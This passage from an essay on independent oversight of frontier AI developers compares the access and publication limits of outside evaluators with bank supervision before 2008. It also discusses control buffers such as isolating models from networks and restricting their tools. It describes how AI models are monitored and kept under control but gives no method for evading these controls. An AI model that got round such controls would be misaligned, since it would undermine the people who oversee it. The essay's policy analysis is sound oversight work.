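| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

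Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

These arrangements fall short of what OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

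How much the public learns depends heavily on the redactions. METR reviewed four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the hidden information mattered little to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. It mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help competitors move faster.

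Companies have secrets worth protecting, but Reuters was told that what a developer considers a trade secret can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR could at least tell readers how much information was missing, so they could treat its conclusions with some caution. A AAA rating alone gave investors no similar reason for caution.

Developers and evaluators have also discussed a rule against people working inside two companies at once. The rule would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies. Bank supervisors learned a great deal in 2007 by asking eleven firms the same questions, because they could see from the careful firms what the careless ones could have done.

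### Which lessons carry over from finance?

The clearest lesson is that overseers need different sources of evidence. The common-cause calculation shows that adding a supervisor with separate evidence helps much more than adding one who reads the same reports. The UK institute's own tests are therefore valuable, even if they are less thorough than a developer's. The AI Office's power to test models could also be valuable, but only if the office uses it; the four bank agencies' power to override ratings did little good before 2008.

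At Washington Mutual, the FDIC needed permission from the bank's main supervisor to look more closely, and the supervisor sometimes refused. Transluce is in a similar position, because OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Unlike the FDIC, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so refusing will at least embarrass OpenAI.

Washington Mutual's supervisor did too little about the hundreds of problems that examiners recorded at the bank. METR and Apollo can publish warnings but cannot stop a company from using a dangerous model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three American proposals and argues that the government should define what counts as safe enough, rather than only how to measure it. That would make it clearer when someone has to act. It would also create a single official standard, and any error in it could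 affect every developer.

Other lessons from finance are harder to apply. Bank supervisors had the leverage ratio as a crude alternative to ratings and models. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computing power used to train a model, which regulators can measure without judging the model's behavior. But Brundage and colleagues explain that one common version of this measure, which counts only the first stage of training, has become a worse guide because later training and the computing power a model uses while answering now matter more.

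AI also has no close equivalent to bank capital. If a bank's risk model is wrong, shareholders' money can absorb at least some of the loss. A developer can set money aside for lawsuits, but money cannot undo the release of a dangerous capability. Mehta's buffers are therefore practical controls, such as isolating a model from networks, restricting the tools it can use and slowing its release.

Such controls, like a limit on the face value of UBS's super-senior tranches, could work even if a test was wrong. But Mehta would tighten or loosen them according to the model's scores, so an inaccurate score could weaken them just when they were needed. Applying some of them to every highly capable model, whatever its test results, would avoid this but would also slow down many models that turned out to be safe.
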